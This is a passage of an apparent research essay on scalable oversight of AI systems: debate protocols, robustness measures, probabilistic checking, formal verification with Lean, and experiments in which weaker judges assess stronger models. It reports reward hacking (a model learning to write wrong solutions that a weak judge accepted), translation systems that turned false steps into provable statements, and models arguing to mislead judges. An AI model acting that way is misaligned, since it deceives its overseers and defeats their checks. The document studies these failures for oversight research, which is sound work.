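| Papers cited, out of 99 | Fewest bad ones if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds a bad one | Checks for a 95% chance |
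| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 48 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 21 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 10 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 5 |

These figures hold whatever caused the errors. If 17 papers all used the same contaminated samples, a random check would still pick one of them a quarter of the time, though the judge must be able to recognise the contamination. But the figures depend on the majority rule. If journals refuse to publish negative results, 66 sound papers may support a false claim, and checking them one by one won't reveal that the claim is false.

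Backup arguments don't help in the same way. Suppose Alice offers three separate 30-step proofs, each sufficient on its own. If her conclusion is false, each proof has at least one bad step, so at least three of the 90 steps are bad. Checking one step at random finds a bad one with probability at least 1/30, the same as for a single 30-step proof. The number of checks needed depends on the share of the evidence that would have to be bad if the conclusion were false, and adding more proofs of the same length doesn't change that share.

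### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues measure robustness with a number called *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. A set of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. With 66 papers cited, any 17 of them form a sensitive set. The value of ρ is the smallest total weight that can be spread over the sub-claims so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The smallest total comes from giving each cited paper a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

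The judge can also use the weights to decide what to check. If the conclusion is false, the sub-claims that Alice got wrong form a sensitive set, so a judge who picks a sub-claim at random, in proportion to the weights, finds a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. Suppose the claim about the 99 papers also requires that one particular safety trial was sound. An error about that trial alone can overturn the conclusion, so the trial needs a weight of 1, and ρ rises to 4.9. The judge should then check the trial about one time in five, although it is only one of 67 items.

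The method doesn't help with a pure chain of steps, such as a 100-step derivation in which an error in any step can overturn the conclusion by itself. Each step needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 100 and a random check finds a lone flaw 1% of the time.

Sub-claims are often too complex to check directly, so Li and colleagues' protocol splits them repeatedly. Alice divides her claim into q sub-claims and gives an answer for each. Her opponent, Bob, calculates ρ for this division, and Alice loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random by weight, and Alice divides that one. After d rounds, a person checks one small claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

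The complete tree has q^d small claims at the bottom. If Alice's original claim is false, each round moves to another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 sub-claims at each division, a ρ of 4 and three rounds, the tree has 970,299 small claims, and one debate catches Alice with probability at least 1 in 64. About 190 debates, each needing one human judgment, catch her 95% of the time. For a chain, ρ equals q, so ρ^d equals q^d. Splitting a 1,024-step proof in half ten times gives a ρ of 2 at each division, so ρ^d is 2^10, or 1,024, the same as the number of steps.

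Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions. If every division in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, being right with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. In the example, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58. This limit includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't contradict the finding that one check is enough when a critic already knows where the flaw is.

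Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together, not which sub-claims are false, so Alice can't defeat him by hiding the false one. But the protocol assumes the person at the end makes no mistakes. If that person wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice has only a 15% chance of getting through 190 debates without a rejection. Allowing a few rejections would help, but it would then take several hundred debates to tell true claims from false ones, because Alice may lose only about 2.5% of debates on a false claim, compared with 1% on a true one. With the 66 papers and a single round, a bad argument fails a quarter of the checks, so a 1% false alarm rate does little harm.

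### Prover-estimator debate

Li and colleagues developed their protocol from *prover-estimator debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrects an error in the original theorem that came from how the theorem defined robustness.

Alice, the prover, again divides a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each, and Alice picks one and says whether she thinks his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim, and in the last round a human judges instead of Bob. Alice earns points when a later round shows that Bob was wrong in the direction she named. The points at stake grow each round, so an honest Alice who loses points to a dishonest Bob early on can win back more in the last round, when the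 human judges.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with the obfuscated argument of 1,024 statements. Bob can reply that exactly one statement is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He can then reject the conclusion while giving each statement a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice can earn a large reward only by naming the false statement, and she can't find it either.

Bob could give the same answer to a sound 1,024-step derivation. His estimate for each step would be wrong by only 0.1 percentage points, so an honest Alice would gain almost nothing by correcting it. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion of a stable argument is wrong with probability at most ρε, where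 ρ is the fractional block sensitivity. If each of the 66 papers has a 1% chance of being bad, the conclusion has at most a 3.9% chance of being wrong, while the limit for a chain of 100 steps with the same chance of error per step is 100%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI system that submits a large change to a program. Bob may be unable to find a bug, but he can estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice must supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if any one of them turns out to prove little.

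The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Bob's includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three sub-claims but about a billion for ten, so Alice can't divide a claim into 99 papers at once. The guaranteed reward for honesty is also small. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds of division, it averages 1/256 of a point, so training debaters this way would take many debates to tell it from noise. Bob's success is guaranteed only on average across questions, and his strategy has to adapt to Alice's. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does.

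### Arguments that have no robust version

Barnes and Christiano doubted that robust arguments could justify many important decisions, and neither protocol resolves that doubt. Both protocols guard against misleading arguments by rejecting fragile arguments, including correct ones. An honest debater may not have even the one robust argument they need.

Li and colleagues reply that people should distrust an argument that depends on every piece of evidence being right when each piece needs a fuzzy human judgment. This is reasonable for a survey of medical studies. It doesn't help with a claim that a program has no security holes, because one hole makes the claim false however many parts are sound. A mathematical proof also fails if one step is wrong, but people rightly trust many proofs because each step can meet a much higher standard than a fuzzy judgment.

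It is less clear how often fuzzy questions lack a robust argument. The physicists in Barnes and Christiano's debates might have done better by offering many independent pieces of evidence instead of one long explanation. But a model may give correct answers that it can't support in this way. For example, a model that learned a language from text alone might translate a sentence correctly but have no evidence that a person could check.

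### Tests that any error can upset

When an argument is a chain of steps, the judge may still be able to test its result, for instance by substituting a solution back into its equation. The substitution takes the same work whether the derivation had 100 steps or 10,000.

Substituting an answer into the equations shows only that it satisfies them. In the problem about the smallest product of three positive numbers, a judge who substituted the numbers that gave 576 would have found that they satisfied all three equations, but another solution gave a smaller product, 1/576. Showing that a product is the smallest takes a further argument, which could be long. A correct result also doesn't prove that the derivation was sound, since two errors might cancel.

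Some tests are designed so that an answer with any error in it will probably fail. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The claim is false if even one of the million entries in C is wrong. Recalculating one entry takes 1,000 multiplications, so recalculating all of them takes a billion. Checking entries at random is no better than checking random steps of a derivation.

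The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster test in 1977. The judge tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, and multiplies A by the result. The judge then compares the final column with C times r. If C is correct, the two always match. The test takes about three million multiplications, less than 1% of the work of recalculating C.

A small example shows how the check catches an error. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose C has 51 in place of 50.

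| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Error found? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The check detects the error whenever the coin for its column gives a 1, which happens half the time. If a row contains several errors, they may cancel for some values of r. But switching the coin for one wrong entry changes the row's total error, whatever the other coins show, so at most one of that coin's two values can hide the errors. A wrong C therefore fails the check at least half the time. Twenty repetitions take 60 million multiplications and reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million. A mismatch also shows which row contains the error, and recalculating that row takes another million multiplications.

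Each test covers all the entries at once, which is possible because multiplication has a simple algebraic structure. A judge would need this kind of block test to find a flaw in a derivation by repeated halving. The test never raises a false alarm if the arithmetic is exact, but if a computer rounds its results, the judge has to allow small mismatches and can then miss small errors.

### Proofs that a judge can sample

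Theorists have extended this idea from products of tables to proofs in general. In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the author rewrites the proof so that any error affects many parts of it. The judge then reads a few randomly chosen bits.

Polynomials can spread a small change across most of a list. A list of 100 numbers determines a curve of degree at most 99 that passes through them, and the curve's heights at 10,000 points make a longer list. Two different curves of this kind meet at no more than 99 points, so changing one of the original numbers changes at least 9,901 of the 10,000 heights. A judge comparing the two original lists would have to look in the right place to find the difference, but a judge comparing the longer lists would find one at a random point at least 99% of the time.

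This is only part of the construction, because the judge has no correct list to compare with. The author must also express the rules for valid steps as algebraic conditions, and the judge must test whether the list really comes from a curve of the right kind. The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in 1992, shows that this works for any proof that a computer can check step by step. The rewritten proof is only moderately longer, and the judge reads the same number of bits however long the original was. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof of the permitted length, any text the author submits fails each test at least half the time, so it has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten tests.

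The theorem is consistent with the result that confirming n separate steps takes n checks, because that result applies to an answer checked as originally written. Here the writer of the answer does extra work to make it easy to test. Related ideas underlie the computation-heavy cryptographic proofs that Arun and colleagues avoided by using two servers.

These methods also need an exact rule for what counts as a valid step. Li and colleagues note that their limit applies only when human judgment is a black box, and that stronger protocols exist for computations whose workings can be inspected. Using those protocols on human judgment would essentially require reading the code that produces it, which they consider implausible. They also describe a 2026 result by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi that uses one prover and no opponent. It works if the computation gives the right result even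 when a small share of the judgments is wrong, or if the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. A literature survey might meet the first condition, but there is no obvious reason to expect people's opinions about essays to meet the second.

### Machines that read every step

A judge can also leave the reading to a machine. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are programs in which people write definitions and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every inference. Longer proofs still need more checks, but each check takes little computation and gives the same result every time. A sound proof of a million steps therefore doesn't accumulate the false alarms that a human judge would raise.

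Rewriting the proof used to be most of the work. Fifteen people took six years to do this for the Feit–Thompson theorem, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper. This theorem is one part of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof of the classification, written by about 100 mathematicians, fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

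In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of the whole classification. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, or about 2,900 lines for each page of the original. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof needed far more lines per page, about 100,000, probably because the short published version relies on much earlier mathematics that the formal version also has to prove.

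The work on the classification exposed errors that human readers had missed for decades. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The largest concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, traces it to a 1986 proof that relied on a false statement, and names a group that is a counterexample. The team worked with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and proved a new theorem to fill the gap. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the finished proof follows the original but takes a different route around this gap.

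The classification was therefore true, although one of its published proofs contained a false step that had stood for 40 years. In the OR model, that step makes the written proof wrong. For someone who only wants to use the theorem, the error was repairable, but nobody could be sure of that until someone repaired it.

Formal proofs also reduce the work of checking how steps fit together. An earlier Chinese project, FormaTheoria, had formalised four major theorems on the way to the classification by August 2026. 韩 reports that its proof network has 30,298 statements and 186,187 links. If any two statements could conflict undetected, someone would have to check about 459 million pairs. In Lean, a proof can use only the assumptions and earlier results it names, so the computer has to check only the links. If step 71 relies on x being positive, the proof won't pass until someone supplies that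 assumption.

### From testing programs to proving things about them

The same method works on software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. A machine-checked proof, which took years of expert work, shows that the code meets its specification for every input.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported using Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. All the libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a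 Russian news report, says the researchers turned these tests into formal statements. Claude had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash.

The number of these inputs has more than 150 million digits, so even billions of fuzz tests cover almost none of them. A bug that appears on only a few inputs can go undetected through years of testing. A proof covers all the inputs by reasoning about the program. According to OpenNET, the proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody has to read them, because the proof assistant checks them.

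### What people still have to check

A proof assistant confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but people still have to decide whether it is the theorem they wanted. For the classification of finite simple groups, they must check that the formal definitions describe the right objects, including 18 infinite families of groups and 26 sporadic ones. This takes real work, but the amount doesn't depend on the length of the proof.

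A theorem about software may cover much less than the word "verified" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs about the 123 libraries apply to 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. The proofs show that the program exits normally in a model of a particular processor and operating system. A library that misread every date would meet this condition as long as it didn't crash.

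In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that someone has proved. He adds that even seL4 had bugs, despite extensive review. Anthropic and Theorem worked from the compiled program, which he considers an improvement. The proof then doesn't depend on the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and may have bugs of its own. But people still have to trust the proof assistant and the model of the processor and the operating system.

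Tolmach and Klaus divide the remaining work into two questions: whether the formal model matches the real program, and whether the specification matches what people want. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress how much expertise this takes, but their examples support the point. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a system for storing data across several computers. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original paper on Raft, the algorithm Etcd uses. The result passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such descriptions from leading models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code.

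A translation can also remove the error that the judge is looking for. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered correct steps from mathematical solutions to make them false, then had eight AI systems translate both versions into Lean. One altered step was "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", where the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One system, Kimina, let x be any real number when it translated the correct version, but made x a whole number when it translated the false one. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean could accept a proof of the false claim.

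All four systems trained specially for translation often turned false steps into provable statements, and the ones that translated correct steps best did this most often. The four general-purpose models did it much less often. Cornish and colleagues could detect a mistranslation only when it turned a false step into a true statement or a true step into a false one, so they treat their figures as a lower limit on how often translation changes the meaning.

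*LeanSide* (2026) found a similar pattern in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The statement would not compile in Lean as written, so the system kept revising it until it did, correcting the student's mistake in the process.

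These errors matter most when the judge wants to know whether a particular written answer is sound. In the derivation that drops a factor of two at step 62, the translator might restore the factor, and the computer would then approve a derivation that the author never wrote. To rule this out, someone has to compare every step with its translation, which means reading everything. If the judge cares only whether the final theorem is true, unfaithful translations of the steps in between don't matter. The computer has still checked a complete proof, and people need to compare only the final statement and its definitions with what they meant.

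Tolmach and Klaus suggest comparing a program with its formal model by running both on the same generated inputs. If the results differ, at least one of the two needs correcting. Matching results don't prove that the two always behave the same way, and the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both share.

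## What can oversight experiments with two fixed answers show about open-ended work?

Early experiments on debate mostly gave the judge two fixed answers, one of them right. Someone who asks an AI system for a research plan or a large program gets a single answer, with no guarantee that it is right. How far the experiments apply to such open-ended work depends on how having a second answer helped the judges in each one, and on whether any judges had to work without that help.

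### Judges who could read 650 characters

In 2019, Ought had judges work out what the author of a music review thought of the album. A judge could read at most 650 characters of the review, which was never all of it. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong one. Neither could misquote the review, and the judge could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer.

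Each question started a new round. Both experts replied, and a different judge, under the same limit, had to decide which reply was honest, asking more questions if necessary. If every judge used all six questions, three layers of questions would take 259 judgments (1 + 6 + 36 + 216). One case ran for over two months, with 42 questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never reached a verdict. Ought then had the experts agree on a single branch to explore, so that three layers would take four judgments.

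Judges at every level had all three benefits of a second answer. They knew that one expert was honest, they could compare two replies to the same question, and they could follow up on contradictions. They also had help from people who had already read the text, which is closer to what a critic provides. Even so, Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, partly because a participant who misread a question could let the dishonest expert win. Every judge saw two answers, so the experiments can't show how much the second one contributed.

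*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a later study with hidden texts, had clearer results. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing one adviser and 60% unaided. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. But the unaided judges had not seen the text, and the debaters quoted it. Kenton and colleagues note that in this study quotes alone helped judges more than quotes and arguments together. Much of the gain may therefore have come from access to the text.

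### Nine tasks with two options

In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues added tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models served as judges, three of them weaker than the debaters. The study used 128 questions from each of its nine tasks.

| Type of task | Debate compared with one adviser, assigned the wrong option half the time | Debate compared with the judge unaided |
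| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, with the text hidden from the judge (3 tasks) | Better | Better for all but the weakest judge, but worse than giving the judge the text |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge (5 tasks) | Better | Better for one judge, worse for two, no clear difference for one |
| Questions with images (1 task) | Better | No clear difference |

The unaided judge also saw both options and knew that one was right, so every comparison in the table is between ways of helping a judge who already has a second answer. Outside the reading tasks, adding arguments helped such a judge only a little. The study can't show how much having the second answer helped, because every judge had it.

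The options also didn't resemble two long answers that differ in one place. For a set of school mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues sampled 32 short programs per problem and kept one that gave the right result and one that didn't. For a set of logic puzzles, they took a correct chain of reasoning and swapped "is" and "is not" in its statements, so a judge comparing the two chains finds a contradiction at almost every step.

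Even in these short logic puzzles, the judge sometimes chose wrongly after a debater had found the flaw. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates in which their strongest judge chose wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

In another experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the option it believed. It picked the right option on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the text questions without a hidden source and 71% of the image questions. When it picked the wrong one, judges noticed far more often if an opponent argued for the other option. With only two options, an opponent of the wrong one is always defending the right one, whereas someone who opposes a bad research plan may have only another bad plan to offer.

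### When the options were outputs of a function

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots meant to create a larger gap in expertise. Judges who couldn't program had to say which of two outputs a function would produce, the correct one or a wrong one invented by GPT-4. In each pilot, five judges heard ten debates and ten single advisers, each of whom argued for a randomly chosen output.

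| | Right after a debate | Right after one adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot 1, easier functions, GPT-4 Turbo arguing | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pilot 2, harder functions, Claude 3 Opus arguing | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

These numbers are too small to rank the two methods, but they show that the advisers rarely fooled anyone. The setting was supposed to represent an AI system that can mislead people, so the researchers concluded that it was invalid and did not count the result against debate.

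Judges hardly needed an adviser for some questions. One function adds the previous three values, starting from 0, 0 and 1, and the options for the value at position 8 were 21 and 24. The sequence is easy to continue by hand (1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24). Another function returns two counts in round brackets, and the wrong option had square ones. When a model had to claim that "Hello world" contains one sentence beginning with the word "I", it argued for a metaphorical reading of the code, and the judge rejected the argument.

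Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function. Given 8 and base 3, it returns 222, because it subtracts the base at each step. A function that converts numbers to another base would divide instead and return 22, which was one of the options. The code looks like such a conversion, so a judge has to follow the steps to see that 22 is wrong.

Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for a wrong output if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and it sometimes switched sides on easy questions. Making the questions harder led the model defending the right output to make mistakes as well.

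The second pilot came close to a much better test. The researchers recorded what each function did step by step and had a model alter the record to support the wrong output. In refereed delegation, the referee looks for the step where two such records diverge. But the researchers used the records only in the models' prompts. The judges got the two outputs and the arguments, so they could not locate the error by comparing the records.

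### One answer, with or without a critic

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solves a problem and a weaker judge labels that one solution correct or incorrect, rather than choosing between fixed options. The judge sees the solution either alone or alongside the solver's defence of it, a critic's opinion, or a full debate between solver and critic.

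The study covers 976 programming problems, 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark and about 740 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Its measure is macro-F1, which weighs performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.38.

| Task | Solver and critic / judge | Solution alone | With solver's defence | With critic's opinion | Full debate |
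| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
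| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate, because the judge did better after a debate than after hearing only the solver's defence. Judging from the solution alone is a harder baseline to beat, since a defence can mislead the judge. Against that baseline, a critic clearly helped in four pairings. In the mathematics pairing of the two gpt-oss models, debate only reversed the drop in the judge's performance that the defence had caused.

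Part of the critic's benefit also came from a weak baseline. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge scored 0.66 when it saw only the solution. This rose to 0.75 when Elasky and colleagues removed instructions that had made the judge too suspicious of correct solutions, and to 0.79 when they also used a judge as strong as the critic. The score with a critic's opinion stayed at 0.85 in all three setups, so the critic's contribution fell from 0.19 to 0.06.

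In one programming problem, the critic helped the judge in the way the theory of debate predicts. The task was to build a tree of n points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number. The program rejected totals below n, but it should have rejected all totals below 2n − 1, the smallest possible. The judge, working alone, retraced the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case of three points with a total of 3, where the smallest possible total is 5. The judge could confirm this with a little arithmetic, and rejected the program.

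In another case, Elasky and colleagues describe a critic that correctly said a program failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the code handled this case separately. In the reviewed transcripts on code, this model checked the solution itself in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the solution, and in 16% when it also saw a critic's opinion. Pointing out a single flaw saves the judge work only if the judge still checks whether that flaw is real.

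### A second answer without the guarantee

In earlier debates run by Elasky and Nakasako, from the same research group, two models each wrote a program, and the judge could approve both, one or neither. When both programs failed their tests, a judge who had heard the models debate gave the right verdict 11% of the time, compared with 62% when each model had only defended its own program. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that the judge took a lively dispute as a sign that one program had to be correct, though nobody had promised that.

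The 11% probably exaggerates the problem. Elasky and colleagues later traced the false approvals to the benchmark, where they flagged faults in 646 of 1,140 tasks. One task specified a series from 1 to 10 January inclusive, which is ten days, but its test accepted only nine. Both models returned ten and the judge approved, but the test marked both answers wrong, so the approval counted as an error. The group then abandoned the benchmark, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain with correct labels.

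One experiment on cleaner programming problems compared one solver defending its solution with two independent solvers defending theirs. The judge labelled each solution. Adding the second solver changed macro-F1 from 0.70 to 0.72 for the larger Qwen pairing, which is within the noise, and lowered it from 0.69 to 0.64 for the smaller one. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a second answer without a guarantee that one of the two is correct, and the second answer did not help. But each solution came with an argument in its favour, and the programs were short.

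### Longer work

Most recent oversight experiments still use short tasks, even when their purpose is to prepare for long ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) name open-ended research and the records of coding agents as targets, but use competition mathematics so they can check the judge. They trained a model on a weaker model's verdicts. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

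In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. That is plenty for naming one bad step in a derivation, but could be too little to explain why a year-long research project rests on a misleading choice of data.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps only questions on which two expert models naturally disagree, so that neither model has to be assigned a false position. This makes the dispute more realistic, but it removes every question on which both experts make the same mistake, so the results can't show what a judge would do about those.

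*Time to REFLECT* uses longer material, planting one failure at a time in the records and reports of AI research agents. Judges score the original and the altered version separately, and succeed if the original scores higher. Ties count as misses. The best of 14 models succeeded on 46% of reasoning failures, 55% of tool-use failures and 48% of report failures. The rule on ties may explain why two models scored 0% on reasoning, when random scores would do much better.

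Judging a record step by step raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on failures in reasoning from 24% to 55%, and GPT-5.4's from 37% to 56%. Some failures, such as a report that drifts off its topic, were easier to see in the whole record. Judges were most accurate when they compared both versions directly and reasoned before answering, but these settings also used more computation, which may explain part of their accuracy.

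These pairs are suited to testing the claim about length, but they can't fully test single-answer judging. Although the originals lack the planted failure, they may contain others, so a judge who rejects an original could be right. Only the ranking of the two versions has a known correct answer.

In open-ended work, the judge may also see the flaw and not know how to assess it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether a future AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about that even after a critic has pointed out the experiment. There is also little evidence from human judges. In 2025, *Confirmation bias* reported no known case in which they did better with an oversight protocol than with a modern frontier model that just argued for the answer it believed.

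### An experiment that would isolate the asymmetry

To separate the effects, an experiment would have to ask the same question in every condition, such as "Is answer A acceptable?" A is sound half the time and otherwise has one flaw planted at a random step. The judge sees A alone, next to a matched rival (a copy that differs only where flaws have been planted), or next to an independent rival that takes another route. For some pairs, the judge is promised that exactly one answer is sound. For the rest, the judge gets no such promise, and both answers may be sound or both flawed.

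Proofs of a stated theorem would suit this kind of experiment well, because both answers must end in the same line, so the result can't reveal the flaw. The sound versions should come from computer-checked proofs. Longer proofs should contain more steps of the same difficulty rather than padding. The judge has the same total effort to spend in every condition, and software highlights the lines where matched answers differ.

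The table gives the OR model's predictions for a judge that can make 50 checks and recognises every flaw it checks. Without the promise, four kinds of pair are equally common: both sound, only A flawed, only B flawed, and both flawed. When matched answers are both flawed, they share the same flaw.

| What the judge sees | Correct verdicts on A, 100 steps | Correct verdicts on A, 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
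| A alone | 75% | 52.5% |
| Independent rival, with or without the promise | 75% | 52.5% |
| Matched rival, no promise | 87.5% | 76% |
| Matched rival, with the promise | 100% | 100% |

If the argument about searching is right, a matched rival's advantage with the promise should grow from 25 points to almost 48. Without it, half of the matched pairs show no difference, and the judge has to search those as if A were alone.

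If comparison mainly supplies a shared yardstick, pairs should also help with short answers, independent rivals should help too, and the benefit should not grow with length. For the judge who sums noisy impressions of every step, the signal detection formulas give a promised independent pair an advantage of about four points at 100 steps and one point at 1,000.

An independent rival might lower accuracy below the figure for A alone, because differences in style could distract the judge. One more condition should test whether judges can recognise the flaws when they don't have to search for them. It would show A alone with one line marked, either the flawed line or, if A has no flaw, a random one. If accuracy stays low in this condition, searching for the flaw is not the main difficulty.

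With 200 trials in each cell, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish most of these predictions, but detecting the small differences that the yardstick account predicts would take thousands of trials. Testing two lengths under six conditions (A alone, A with a marked line, and the four kinds of pair) requires 2,400 judgments, which is cheap with model judges but expensive with mathematicians.

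The condition most relevant to open-ended work is the one with an independent rival answer and no promise that either answer is sound. Two teams that write separate research reports will rarely produce matching steps, and nobody can guarantee that either report is sound. In this condition, the OR model predicts no benefit from the second answer, at any length.
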